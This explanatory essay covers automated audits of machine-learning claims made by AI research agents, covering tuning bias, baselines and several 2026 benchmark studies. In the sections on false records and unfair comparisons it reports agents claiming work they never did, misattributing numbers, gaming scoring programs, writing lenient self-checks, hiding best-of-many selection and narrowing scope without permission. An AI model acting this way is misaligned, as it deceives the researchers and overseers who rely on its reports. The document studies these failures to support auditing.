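# Using reality-check protocols to audit machine-learning claims made by AI agents

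## What a reality-check study does, and why agents' claims call for one

A reality-check study re-tests machine-learning improvements that other researchers have published, under the same conditions for every method. In machine learning, programs learn rules from examples. In most experimental papers in the field, researchers propose a method, run it beside an older one, and report that theirs scores higher. In *Are We Learning Yet?*, Liao, Taori and colleagues (2021) collected 107 critical surveys from computer vision, language processing, recommender systems and other subfields. They found the same comparison mistakes across subfields, and many advances that did not hold up under closer examination.

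AI agents now produce claims of the same form, and people have trouble checking them fast enough. Software might routinely apply the checks of a reality-check study to claims made by other software. Whether that would work depends on the details of the checks, which are easiest to see on a single claim.

### One claim, taken apart

An agent might claim that "method A beats method B by two points on dataset D". Dataset D is a collection of examples with known answers, such as emails that people have sorted into spam and not spam. A method is a procedure that turns such examples into a model, which is a program that sorts new emails.

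Researchers divide D into training, validation and test data. They fit the model on the training data. Every method also has hyperparameters, settings such as model size that researchers must choose because the method does not learn them. They try several values and keep the one that does best on the validation data (also called development data). This process is called tuning, and a method's tuning budget is the number of settings it may try or the amount of computing it may use. Researchers set the test data aside until the end, then use them to measure the result they report in the paper.

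The two points come from a metric, a rule that turns a model's answers into a score. A common metric is accuracy, which Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines as correct predictions divided by all predictions. If A sorts 82 of 100 test emails correctly and B sorts 80, A leads by two percentage points. Liao and colleagues call a dataset together with its metric a learning problem, and a benchmark is a learning problem that people treat as a sign of progress on a wider task, such as spam filtering in general. Method B is the baseline, the existing method that A has to beat. A full claim also states how much computing A needs, since few people want a two-point gain that takes a hundred times the computing.

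Comparing a model with a baseline can show whether the model learned anything only if the comparison uses data held out from training. The University of Edinburgh's *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models* compares a linear model with one that gives the same constant answer to every input. The linear model can never do worse on the training data, even if the data are random noise, because a constant is a linear model with its weights at zero.

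Validation and test data should be kept apart because the best of several test scores can be partly luck. The University of Cambridge's *Dataset splitting* gives an example with 900 training items and 100 test items. An existing method scores 68%. The researcher's own method scores 64%, then 62% after a change of settings, and 77% after eight experiments, when the researcher stops and reports the result. Suppose that both methods classify 40% of all items reliably and guess on the rest, so that each has a true accuracy of 70%, and that new settings only reshuffle the guesses. A single run then reaches 77% or more about one time in twenty (at least 37 heads in 60 coin flips), and the best of eight independent runs does so nearly one time in three. With only 100 test items, chance alone typically moves the gap between two such methods by five or six points, so a two-point lead would be even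 weaker evidence. With 10,000 test items, chance would move the gap by about half a point.

Even a clean benchmark result supports a narrower claim than the score suggests. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* argues that scores do not carry over from one dataset to another, even a similar one, whereas rankings of models carry over surprisingly well. Models that ranked high on ImageNet, the photograph collection at the centre of research in the 2010s, also tended to rank high elsewhere. "A beats B" is therefore a more useful claim than "A scores 82%", but only to the extent that the comparison was fair. For language models, even the ranking is in doubt, because they train on huge crawls of the internet and a worse model may rank higher simply because it has seen more material like the test. The extreme case is contamination,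 where the training data contain test data or close copies of them.

### The three steps

A reality-check study first reruns A and B under a common protocol, with the same fixed data splits, model size, tuning budget, selection rule and metric for both. It then adds a trivial baseline, a method so simple that failing to beat it clearly refutes the claimed advance. Finally, it tests the claim on data or conditions beyond those in the original report (dataset widening).

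Liao and colleagues distinguish internal validity, whether the measurement on one learning problem is sound, from external validity, whether the result also holds for related problems. The common protocol and the trivial baseline mostly address internal validity, while dataset widening addresses external validity. A gain can fail on either count. A reported improvement is an illusory gain if it is absent or has another cause once the comparison is fair, which can happen without any dishonesty. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2024) describes an example from metric learning, where a model learns which items resemble each other. Papers that introduced new ideas had also adopted newer network layers and training procedures, and the combined effect looked like the effect of the idea.

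Researchers also publish weak baselines unintentionally. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) found that 67.1% of the papers it analysed on learning from networks of linked items contain at least one result significantly worse than one another paper had already reported for the same method.

### Reproduction, replication and peer review

Machine-learning researchers have argued for years about reproducibility, and they use its terms somewhat inconsistently. Raff and colleagues sorted 101 papers on the subject and found that the word covered eight separate concerns. In *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), the computing society ACM swapped its definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated" to agree with usage in other sciences. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), by the organisers of a reproducibility programme at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning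 conference, uses a different scheme. It reserves "replicable" for work on different data and uses "robust" for new code on the same data. The US National Academies' definition, quoted in *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (2020), also ties replication to new data.

ACM's current definitions are the plainest for computational work. An independent team reproduces a result by obtaining it again with the authors' code and data, and replicates it by obtaining it with materials the team developed itself.

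Reproduction and replication can both succeed even when a gain is illusory. Suppose "A beats B" compares A, tuned over 200 settings, with B at settings chosen years ago for a different dataset. One team runs the released code and gets 82 for A and 80 for B, which reproduces the claim. Another team writes both methods from scratch, uses the paper's settings, and gets similar scores, which replicates it. The two-point difference may still come entirely from tuning. Raff and colleagues make the general point that a result can be strictly reproducible yet meaningless, because the error is in the set-up and a faithful rerun copies it.

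By reading a paper, a peer reviewer can notice that it omits how B was tuned, and can ask, but can't find out what B would have scored with 200 settings of its own. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a pilot at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, in which each of the 22,977 papers in full review received one AI-written review alongside the human ones. More reviews add opinions on the experiments in the paper, but they don't supply the missing run of B.

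An automated checker could do two different jobs. A record check tests whether the reported numbers and methods match the code and logs. A comparison check, which is what reality-check studies do, tests whether the reported gain survives a fair comparison. *AutoTuneBench* (2026) studies agents that speed up the software behind language models. It reports that the best version of one small routine ran 10.6 times as fast as the naive file at the start of the search, but only 2.03 times as fast as a fair baseline. Both ratios are correct measurements, so a record check would accept the larger one, and only a comparison check would replace it with the smaller.

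### What agents do, and who can check it

A research agent is an AI system that plans, codes, runs and reports experiments with little human help. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys such systems, some of which run the whole process from idea to finished manuscript in a single loop. Producing a paper this way was already cheap in 2024. *Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming* (2026) cites an estimate of $15 per paper for the AI Scientist, a system from that year.

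The scale has grown since then. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, gave groups of ordinary coding agents a short statement of scope and no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced notes, drafts and formal proofs in five areas of optimization theory and physical science. Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that they would need months to review everything, and they found no major scientific error in the part they have checked. However, this work was outside machine learning, and a proof assistant, a program that verifies each step of a proof, had certified several of the results. No such program exists for the claim that one machine-learning method outperforms another.

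Submissions to arXiv, the server where researchers post papers before or without journal review, have also risen. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, and from October 2026 arXiv limited everyone to two new submissions a month. Contaldi (2026), in *Is the arXiv Apocalypse upon us?*, dates a break in the growth rate to between December 2025 and February 2026, just after the release of models that could work autonomously for extended periods.

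However, he finds no such break in the AI categories themselves, where the number of papers had been growing for years. Between 2022 and late 2025, it grew 18% a year in machine learning and 47% a year in artificial intelligence. His counts are therefore poor evidence that agents caused a flood of machine-learning claims in particular, but they strongly suggest that the field already had more papers than anyone could re-test before agents added to them. In September 2026 alone, 5,730 papers were listed under machine learning, or about 190 a day.

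Human checking will not grow on its own to match the volume of new claims. *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026) models an editor who allocates scarce reviewer time among incoming papers. Once technology improves past a threshold in the model, reviewer capacity and the stock of verified knowledge stay flat or decline, even when the editor decides optimally. This result is theoretical, but the pressure on reviewers is observable. The publisher Springer Nature reports that submissions rose by more than 30% in 2025, to 3.1 million.

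Agents could check their own claims as they work, but they seem to do so mostly when required. In *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery* (2026), all eight agents under a checking requirement re-derived their headline numbers from saved inputs, compared with one of eight without it. Checking is also sparse in published work on AI systems that improve themselves. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) examined a random sample of 29 such studies and found a comparison at matched budget in 34% of them and audited reruns in 14%.

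Agents also make the Cambridge problem worse because they can make another attempt with so little effort. If a method with no advantage were tried a hundred independent times on the same test data, instead of eight, its best run would almost always reach 77%. A reader who saw only that run couldn't tell whether the method had any advantage.

Machine-learning claims are unusually easy to re-test. The methods are programs and the data are files, so an auditor needs computers but no laboratory. Of the 24 runnable systems that Ding and colleagues classified, 83% come with released code, but only 38% come with the random seeds or execution traces that a reviewer would need to reproduce a run. A comparison check performs new runs, so it needs a working version of the method but not the original trace.

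### The argument for routine auditing

An auditor is a person, organisation or piece of software that checks a claim it did not produce. The proposal is that an auditor made up mostly of software should routinely put agents' claims through all three steps. The argument for this depends on four premises.

1. People can specify the steps in advance.
2. Software can carry them out reliably.
3. The cost is bearable.
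4. The illusory gains that slip through are limited, or at least known in kind.

A reality-check protocol should be specified in advance because the auditor has to decide which baselines to run, which simple method counts as trivial, which additional datasets are relevant, and how large a difference counts as a gain. An auditor that decides these after seeing the scores can reach whatever verdict it likes, which is the same freedom that made the original claim doubtful. *Big Claims, Small Margins* (2026), a reality check of methods that combine language models with graph data, recommends rules that can be set in advance, such as giving low-compute baselines the same tuning budget as the new method and selecting on validation data only. Such rules are harder to set for claims in new areas, where nobody has yet agreed on the right baseline.

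An auditor may reject a real gain if it breaks method A while installing it, or certify an illusory gain if it breaks or under-tunes method B. It therefore has to tell a failed claim from a failed rerun, which human researchers also find difficult. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (Ellington, 2026) used a language model to construct simple baselines for 36 published scientific tasks. It presents such automation as a practical check on deep learning, in effect adopting the premise of automated auditing for one of the three steps.

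The cost of an audit depends on the number of training runs and the size of the model. Testing one new method and three baselines, with 50 settings each on five datasets, takes 1,000 training runs, not counting repeat runs to measure chance variation. One machine can finish these in an afternoon for a small classifier, but for a large language model they may cost many times the original project's budget. How much expense is bearable also depends on the stakes, since a claim that decides how a company trains its next model justifies a more expensive audit than a claim nobody will use.

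People who read an auditor's verdicts need to know how often it misses errors and which kinds it tends to miss. An auditor that misses one illusory gain in ten is useful to someone who knows that rate and knows that most of the misses involve, for example, contamination. But it does harm if people treat a pass as proof, because they will then trust the false claims it missed more than if no one had audited them.

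The premises also conflict with each other. An auditor could save money by trying ten settings per method instead of fifty, but methods differ in how much tuning they need, so this would penalise the ones that need the most. Auditing only a sample of claims would also save money, but it would leave the rest without a verdict.

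## How claims made by research agents go wrong

An agent's claim that A beats B can go wrong in two ways. The record may be false, which calls for a record check, or the record may be true but the comparison unfair, which calls for a comparison check.

An auditor has to check the record of what the agent ran, including its code, before running new experiments. Suppose an agent reports that A, a spam filter with a new training rule, beats B by 82% to 80%. The agent's code never turns the rule on, and A wins only because the code removes mislabelled emails from A's training data but not from B's. If the auditor reruns the code without reading it, with equal tuning for both filters, A will probably still win, and the auditor will wrongly credit the new rule. If the auditor instead builds A from the paper's description, it will test a method the agent never ran and won't learn where the 82% came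 from. Reading the code first would show the auditor that it needs to compare A and B with the mislabelled emails removed for both.

Doing the record check first also saves money, because it mostly involves reading files and at most requires rerunning a finished solution, whereas a comparison check may need hundreds of training runs.

### How often the record is false

The largest recent test comes from Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*. They asked ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, for unpublished research directions to follow up the scientists' own computational papers. Nine agents each wrote papers on all fifteen directions. The agents had the original code and data, no time limit, and up to five rounds to improve their work. They also received in advance every condition the judge would apply, including the rule that each number in a paper must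 be traceable to a log entry.

Only 21 of the 135 submissions passed the integrity gate, and none met all the scientists' conditions. Eleven of GPT-6-Astra's 15 papers passed the gate, as did 6 from GPT-5.6-Sol and 4 from Claude-Opus-5.5. The other six agents, including the older Claude-Opus-4.8 and Claude-Opus-5, had no papers that passed.

None of the six agents' papers passed the gate, even when Lee and colleagues lowered the requirement from all the integrity items to 90% of them, so the gate's strictness doesn't explain the failures. The agents satisfied only 54% to 67% of the individual items, compared with 98% for GPT-6-Astra. The most common faults were a mismatch between paper and code (90 submissions), numbers that contradict the evidence (85) and claims of work that the agent never completed (68). A record check can find all of these, as well as the misreported baseline results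 in 15 submissions if the agent kept the baseline's logs.

The judge also flagged two rarer faults, misleading comparisons or conclusions in 21 submissions and the use of held-out data during development in 23. Logs can show that an agent looked at held-out data, but measuring how much of the gain came from this requires a new run that doesn't use that data for selection.

The judge was GPT-6-Astra, which was also the top-scoring agent. Lee and colleagues compared its grading with the opinions of scientists, but the scientists commented on the papers' direction, weaknesses and quality without checking numbers against logs, so the comparison is weak evidence about the integrity verdicts. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) regraded 30 of the submissions with Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 12 of them, while the original judge had passed 6. Both judges rated the OpenAI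 agents' papers cleanest and the open-weight agents' papers worst, so the ordering of these broad groups looks more trustworthy than the figure of 21 in 135.

False records are also common on tasks closer to the "A beats B" claim. In *DeltaML-Bench*, Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney (2026) gave agents 48 published machine-learning papers with their code and data, and asked them to improve on each paper's result. The researchers checked the runs for specification gaming, which means getting a good score without doing the task. Their audit software searched for results typed directly into the code, missing model files, and training logs that were too short or didn't match the reported score. A language model also read the log of each run.

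The audit mostly looks for false records, such as a score recorded without any training. It was run on agents using two different scaffolds, which are the software that manages a model's work and tools. With a standard scaffold, the audit flagged 33.3% of Claude Sonnet 4's six-hour runs and 47.9% of its twelve-hour runs. The rates for GPT-5 were 10.9% and 9.4%. With a scaffold that Moukpe and colleagues had built, the audit flagged no runs from either model. They did not estimate how often the audit misses gaming or raises false alarms, so the runs with their scaffold may still have included gaming.

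Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistOne*, audited complete papers from five research systems. They propose a standard called Chain-of-Evidence, under which every claim must lead back through recorded evidence to a source. Each system wrote three papers on each of five problems in computer systems, such as scheduling database transactions, which makes 75 papers. The audit has four checks:

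- **Score verification.** The auditors rerun the submitted solution with the official scoring program and compare the result with the paper's score. They allow a difference of 1%, or three standard deviations of the program's own variation if that is larger.
- **Specification violation.** Language models read the code for breaches of the task's rules and decide by majority vote.
- **Reference verification.** Software looks up every bibliography entry in scholarly databases.
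- **Method-code alignment.** Language models compare the paper's method section with the code, again by majority vote.

| System | Score confirmed | Broke task rules | Invented references | Method matches code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sakana AI-Scientist v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
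| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

The score column omits one problem whose scores depend on hardware speed. Sakana's results for task rules and method matching are hard to interpret, because its default workflow suits training neural networks and clashed with these tasks. Meng and colleagues built ScientistOne, the winning system, around the same standard they used to judge it. Human reviewers confirmed that the flagged scores, rule breaches and references were real faults, but nobody measured how many faults the audit missed.

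Three of the four checks test the record. The check for specification violations differs because a solution can break the rules and still earn the exact score reported in the paper.

### What a false record looks like

In the papers Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked, agents misattributed numbers more often than they invented them. The team took 256 numbers from 18 of the *Into the Unknown* submissions and looked for the source of each in the agent's files. After they set aside settings and extraction errors, 211 real claims remained, and 53 of these lacked support. Of those 53, 47 appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run, and 6 had no source. Because the sample deliberately included many well-supported numbers, they also reweighted it to represent all the numbers in those papers, which put the misattributed share at 81%.

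Some of these errors could create an apparent gain by themselves. In one paper, the agent reported a fidelity of 0.9992 for its proposed method, but the value came from a run of the baseline. Other agents reported the result of a single run as an average over several, or a standard deviation as a mean error. One reported that its method multiplied the number of operations by 1.57, but the only 1.57 in the files was the number of seconds a step took.

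A program that checks only whether a reported number appears somewhere in the agent's files accepts 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore wrote a stricter program, which compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around the same number in the files. It then repeats the search with slightly altered numbers to see whether the match could be a coincidence. The program certified 85 claims, and human annotators judged 78 of them to be correctly sourced.

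However, the program certifies only about a quarter of all claims. In the held-out sample, annotators found a proper source for 19 of the 31 claims it had not certified, so an auditor who treated every uncertified claim as false would be wrong more often than right. The annotators were members of the research team, but they worked without seeing the program's results and agreed closely with each other.

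An agent can also report a real score from the wrong experiment because it looks better. The Sakana system works in stages, and the model that writes the paper receives results from all of them. In one paper, the final solution scored 22.79, but the paper reports 25.39, which came from a side experiment on a different version of the code. Meng and colleagues traced four of Sakana's seven failed score checks to mixing results across stages. One of the four understated the score, which suggests that the causes include carelessness as well as selection of better scores.

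Checking a paper's score is not enough, because the code may not implement the method the paper describes. In an AutoResearchClaw paper on transaction scheduling, the reported score of 3,311 was within about 3% of the score on rerunning, just outside the tolerance. The paper describes a compact encoding for detecting conflicts and a fast approximate cost model, but the code contains neither and calls the full simulator at every step. A team that built the method from the paper's description would therefore be testing something that did not produce the reported score.

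Agents' checks of their own work can repeat the original mistake. Claude-Fable-5 planned a set of experiments for one paper but left four of them out of the program that launched the runs. It then wrote a checker that took its list of required experiments from the same program, so the checker reported 41 of 41 runs complete. Lee and colleagues read through the work behind 64 submissions and found some kind of overly lenient self-checking in 58. An independent auditor would have to build its list of experiments from the plan or the paper's claims, and then look for the runs.

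### When the record is true and the comparison is unfair

One task in the Chain-of-Evidence audit is to rearrange a data table so that a language model can reuse more of its earlier computation. A DeepScientist solution scored 0.697, which the auditors reproduced, but it raised its score by moving values into the wrong columns, which damaged the table. The scoring program didn't detect this because it counts rows and characters but doesn't check that values stay in their columns.

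Only two of five model judges flagged the paper, too few to count as a violation. The judges did flag an AI-Researcher paper that used the same trick, but only one of five flagged a ScientistOne paper that used it. ScientistOne was therefore counted as having zero violations even though at least one of its solutions exploited the scoring program. Checking the reported number against the code would not have caught this, because the two match. A comparison check could catch it by requiring every method to keep the table intact.

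A less obvious problem is that an agent may beat a baseline through extra tuning rather than a better method. In Moukpe and colleagues' benchmark, an agent's gain is the percentage by which it beats the figure in the original publication. For one task, classifying photographs of cars, the published accuracy is 76.72%, so an agent that reached 78% would have a gain of (78 − 76.72) / 76.72, or about 1.7%. The agent may search for a better result for up to twelve hours in one run on a high-end graphics processor, while the baseline stays at its published figure. With the same twelve hours of tuning, the original method might also have reached 78%.

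GPT-5 with the search-based scaffold beat the published figure in 49.0% of its twelve-hour runs, and the audit detected no gaming in any of them. Even if all of those results are genuine, nobody knows how many of the gains would remain if the published methods were tuned equally. The benchmark counts any positive difference as a success, so a small gain may also be chance variation between training runs. A few tasks with very large gains raise the average gain to about 10%, so it doesn't represent a typical task. Moukpe and colleagues reasonably present the benchmark as a measure of whether agents can improve on published results, but beating those results doesn't establish that the agents found better methods.

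Selecting the best of many results can make a comparison unfair even when the numbers are accurate. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a case from InnovationEval, an evaluation by the research organisation Epoch AI. Agents trained many nearly identical models, submitted the best result for each dataset, and disclosed this only in passing or not at all. Once the evaluators removed the selection that the task did not allow, little of the claimed improvement remained. A record check that compared an agent's paper with the full logs could find the undisclosed runs, but someone had to recompute the improvement without the selection to learn how much of it was real.

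Agents may also avoid the hard comparison. In 21 of the 64 submissions whose history Lee and colleagues read, the agent had reduced the scope of the work without permission, such as by running fewer experiments or substituting an easier comparison. If the agent reports the change honestly, the record is still accurate, though the claim is weaker than the one the scientist asked for.

None of the four checks covers how thorough a paper's comparisons are, so a paper can pass a record check and still have poor comparisons, as ScientistOne's papers show. Meng and colleagues submitted all 75 papers to an automated reviewer. The two problems it flagged most often were missing comparisons with published baselines and tests of a proxy instead of the whole system. ScientistOne did better than the other systems, with 6 of its 15 papers accepted, but its comparisons still lacked the depth the reviewer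 expected, such as rebuilding a leading method and testing against it head to head.

### Whether better models leave only unfair comparisons

If newer models keep more accurate records, auditors could do fewer record checks and more comparison checks. The best available evidence on whether records have improved comes from comparing successive models from the same company on the same 15 tasks. The table shows how many of each model's 15 submissions had each fault, according to Lee and colleagues' judge.

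| Fault | Claude-Opus-4.8 | Claude-Opus-5 | Claude-Opus-5.5 | GPT-5.6-Sol | GPT-6-Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper and code do not match | 15 | 12 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Numbers contradict the evidence | 12 | 14 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| False claims of completed work | 9 | 11 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Misreported baseline results | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Misleading comparisons or conclusions | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Held-out data used in development | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

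False records clearly became rarer between Claude-Opus-5 and Claude-Opus-5.5. Mismatches between paper and code fell from 12 submissions to 5, and false claims of completed work fell from 11 to 2. GPT-6-Astra has almost none of these faults, but it failed the gate on four papers, and the fault categories explain at most two of those failures. Self-preference by the judge probably doesn't explain the OpenAI models' good results, because when Alfaqeeh and colleagues regraded the papers with a Claude judge, it found even fewer faults in those from OpenAI models.

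The use of held-out data fell least, staying at 2 submissions in one case and falling from 2 to 1 in the other. This would fit the idea that unfair comparisons outlast false records, but the counts are far too small to establish it. Misleading comparisons are evidence against the idea, since they disappeared from the newest models. However, the judge could only flag unfairness that was visible in the paper and files, so it could miss a baseline that ran with too few settings but was logged accurately.

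Record-keeping has not improved in every model, either. None of the papers by DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, a version from August 2026, passed the integrity gate. Claude-Opus-5.5 may also look better than it is. Alfaqeeh and colleagues hypothesize that this is because the judge checks only a few headline numbers per paper. The stricter program certified 14% of Claude-Opus-5.5's numbers, about the same as for the older Claude models, compared with 63% for GPT-5.6-Sol and 76% for GPT-6-Astra. The program misses many properly sourced numbers, so 14% is a lower bound on the share that are properly sourced, and the figure for GPT-6-Astra comes from only four papers.

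The software around the model, called the scaffold, also matters, perhaps as much as the model does. All five systems in the Chain-of-Evidence audit used Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the number of papers whose method matched the code ranged from 3 to 14 out of 15 across systems. AutoResearchClaw did worst. It separates the stages that write the code from the stages that write the paper, so the writing stages have no access to how the solution works. In Moukpe and colleagues' experiment, changing the scaffold reduced the share of Claude Sonnet 4 runs that were flagged from 47.9% to zero. Better record-keeping may therefore come partly from engineering, such as inserting numbers into a paper directly from the result files, which could also help older models.

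The data support the first half of the idea fairly well for the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models, at least on this one benchmark. The second half is plausible but mostly untested, because no auditors in these four studies retuned the baselines to see which gains survived. A record check alone will stop most bad claims from an agent whose papers nearly always fail it, but most claims from an agent like GPT-6-Astra would pass, and an auditor would need the comparison check to find out whether the gains are real.

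## Rerunning baselines under equal conditions

A comparison check starts with new training runs of both the baseline and the new method under a common protocol. Anything that can move the score, apart from the method itself, belongs in the protocol:

- how the data divide into training, validation and test sets
- the model's architecture and size, including any earlier training it starts from
- the preparation of the data, such as how the software crops images
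- the length of training, and the hardware if the limit is in hours
- the tuning budget
- the selection rule, which picks the setting and the saved copy of the model that go on to the test
- the metric
- the number of final runs, because the same method scores differently from each random start

A difference between A and B in any one of these can produce a gain by itself. For years, metric learning researchers let most of them differ.

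### The metric-learning study

A metric-learning method trains a network to turn each item, such as a photograph, into a list of numbers, so that similar items get similar lists. An image search can then return the photographs whose numbers are closest to the query's. The methods differ mainly in their loss, the quantity that training minimizes. The contrastive loss, from 2006, pulls images of the same class together and pushes others apart. The triplet loss, from the same year, requires an image to be closer to one of its own class than to one of another class, by a set margin. By 2019 many researchers were reporting methods with more than twice the accuracy of the contrastive loss.

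Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, found that much of the reported progress in metric learning came from how researchers compared methods. One problem was that methods started from different networks, usually already trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Before any metric learning, the nearest neighbour has the right class for 41.1% of the bird photographs in the CUB200 dataset with GoogleNet and 48.7% with ResNet50. A widely cited 2017 paper used ResNet50 for its own method but compared it with methods that had used GoogleNet, which gave the new method a head start of more than seven percentage points.

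Some differences appeared only in the code. Most papers described a simple way of cropping images, but the official code for several recent ones used a more varied method that helps a network generalise. In the code for a 2019 paper, the researchers froze part of the starting network and noted in a comment that this added two points on CUB200. They didn't mention the freezing in the paper, so a reader would have credited the two points to the new loss.

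Most researchers also had no validation data. They trained on half of the classes, measured accuracy on the other half at regular intervals, and reported the highest value, so they were using the test data to select their results. One popular metric was also poor. It gave an untrained network 81 out of 100 on a dataset of products because the dataset had so many classes, about 20,000.

The baselines were weak. Some of the low scores for the two older losses seem to come from a 2016 paper whose code used only 16 of the 496 possible pairs in a batch of 32 images. The code also set the triplet margin to 1, although the best value is usually around 0.1. Most later researchers copied the low scores instead of running the older losses themselves.

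Musgrave and colleagues then tested 13 losses, plus one combination of a loss with a rule for choosing pairs, on three datasets. Every method used the same starting network, output size, batch size of 32, cropping and optimizer. Each got 50 rounds of Bayesian optimization, an automatic search that uses earlier scores to pick each new setting. In every round, they divided the training classes into four parts, trained on three and validated on the fourth, in rotation. They didn't use the test classes until the end, when they trained each method ten times at its best setting and averaged the results.

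The table gives the percentage of test images whose nearest neighbour has the right class.

| Dataset | Contrastive (2006) | Triplet (2006) | Best later method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB200 (birds) | 68.1 | 64.2 | 67.7 |
| Cars196 (cars) | 81.8 | 79.1 | 85.5 |
| SOP (products) | 73.1 | 72.7 | 76.2 |

On the bird dataset, the contrastive loss from 2006 scored highest. On the car and product datasets, the best later methods lead it by three to four points, with 95% confidence intervals of only a few tenths of a point on either side. Some of the progress was therefore real, but it was far less than a doubling.

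### Similar findings in other subfields

Researchers had already found elsewhere that gains from tuning could be mistaken for progress. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) cites *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (2017) as evidence that more intensive tuning alone can produce an improvement. *Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) studied generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce images while another learns to tell them from real ones. It found that most versions reached similar scores with enough tuning and random restarts, and that none consistently outperformed an early version, the non-saturating GAN.

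In domain generalization, researchers train a model on data from several sources and test it on a source it has never seen, such as a new hospital. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, ran nine algorithms on seven datasets with three model-selection rules. When implemented carefully, plain training on all the sources together matched the best specialised algorithms on every dataset.

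Choosing a selection rule is difficult in this subfield. Validation data from the familiar sources may favour the wrong model, but validation data from the new source would reveal information the test is supposed to withhold. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that an algorithm without a selection strategy is incomplete. An auditor has a practical reason to agree, because if an agent doesn't say how it selected its model, the auditor has to choose a rule, and that choice may determine the audit's result.

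### What extra tuning is worth

The size of the advantage from extra tuning can be calculated. Suppose a researcher tries N random settings and sorts the validation scores from the lowest, v₁, to the highest, v_N. A score drawn at random from this list is no higher than vᵢ with probability i/N, and n independent draws are all no higher than vᵢ with probability (i/N)ⁿ. The best of n draws is therefore exactly vᵢ with probability (i/N)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/N)ⁿ. Dodge and colleagues multiply each score by its probability and add up the results:

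Expected best of n = Σ vᵢ × [(i/N)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/N)ⁿ], summed over i from 1 to N

The calculation uses only scores that the researcher already has, so it needs no further training.

If scores are spread evenly between 70 and 80, the best of n trials averages 70 + 10 × n/(n + 1). One trial averages 75, and the best of 24 averages 79.6. An agent that tries 24 settings for method A and one for baseline B will find A ahead by 4.6 points on average, even if A and B are the same method. With 24 trials each, the expected gap is zero. Five trials for B would raise its average best score to 78.3 and cut the gap to 1.3 points, so a few more runs on an under-tuned baseline can remove most of a false gain.

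Some research agents have this imbalance built in. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka et al., 2025) describes a system that starts from a published paper and its code and looks for an improvement. In its second stage, a coding agent modifies the new method for up to 50 iterations, stopping once a working version beats the baseline. If the new idea is worthless but each independent attempt has an even chance of scoring above the baseline, the agent will report success within five attempts 97% of the time.

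The formula above needs a correction. With two trials that scored 70 and 80, it gives 77.5 as the expected best of two, because it allows the same trial to be drawn twice. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, prove that it underestimates on average whenever n is above one and the scores vary. Their replacement averages the best score over every group of n different trials:

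Expected best of n = Σ vᵢ × C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero if b > a. For the two trials above, the result is 80. The error in the older formula can change a verdict when n is close to N. In simulations with 25 trials, the older formula ranked a simple document classifier above a more complex one at budgets of 20 to 25, although the complex one was better. Both formulas assume that the settings are drawn independently at random, so they don't apply to Bayesian optimization or manual tuning, where each choice depends on earlier results.

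### Larger models and current baselines

The older studies used models far smaller than today's language models, but the same problem has persisted in recent work on optimizers, the rules that adjust a model's weights during training. AdamW has long been the usual optimizer for language models, and researchers have proposed many alternatives that supposedly train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten other optimizers on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters.

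Many earlier comparisons took AdamW's settings from the recipe for GPT-3, a 2020 language model. On a small model, Wen and colleagues made AdamW up to twice as fast by changing only its learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step. Tuning this one setting could therefore speed up the baseline by as much as was claimed for most of the new optimizers.

The protocol has to give every optimizer an equal opportunity to be tuned. Giving them all the same settings would not have made the comparison fair, because AdamW works best with a weight decay of about 0.1, whereas another optimizer, Lion, needs about 0.6.

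Wen and colleagues began near the settings in each optimizer's original paper and changed one hyperparameter at a time. They kept a change only if it lowered the validation loss by more than 0.003, and continued until no change helped. This took too much compute for larger models, so they retuned only the hyperparameters whose best values had shifted with model size or amount of data. For the largest models, they predicted the settings from a curve fitted to the smaller ones. They tested the prediction with one full search for AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters, and the predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best.

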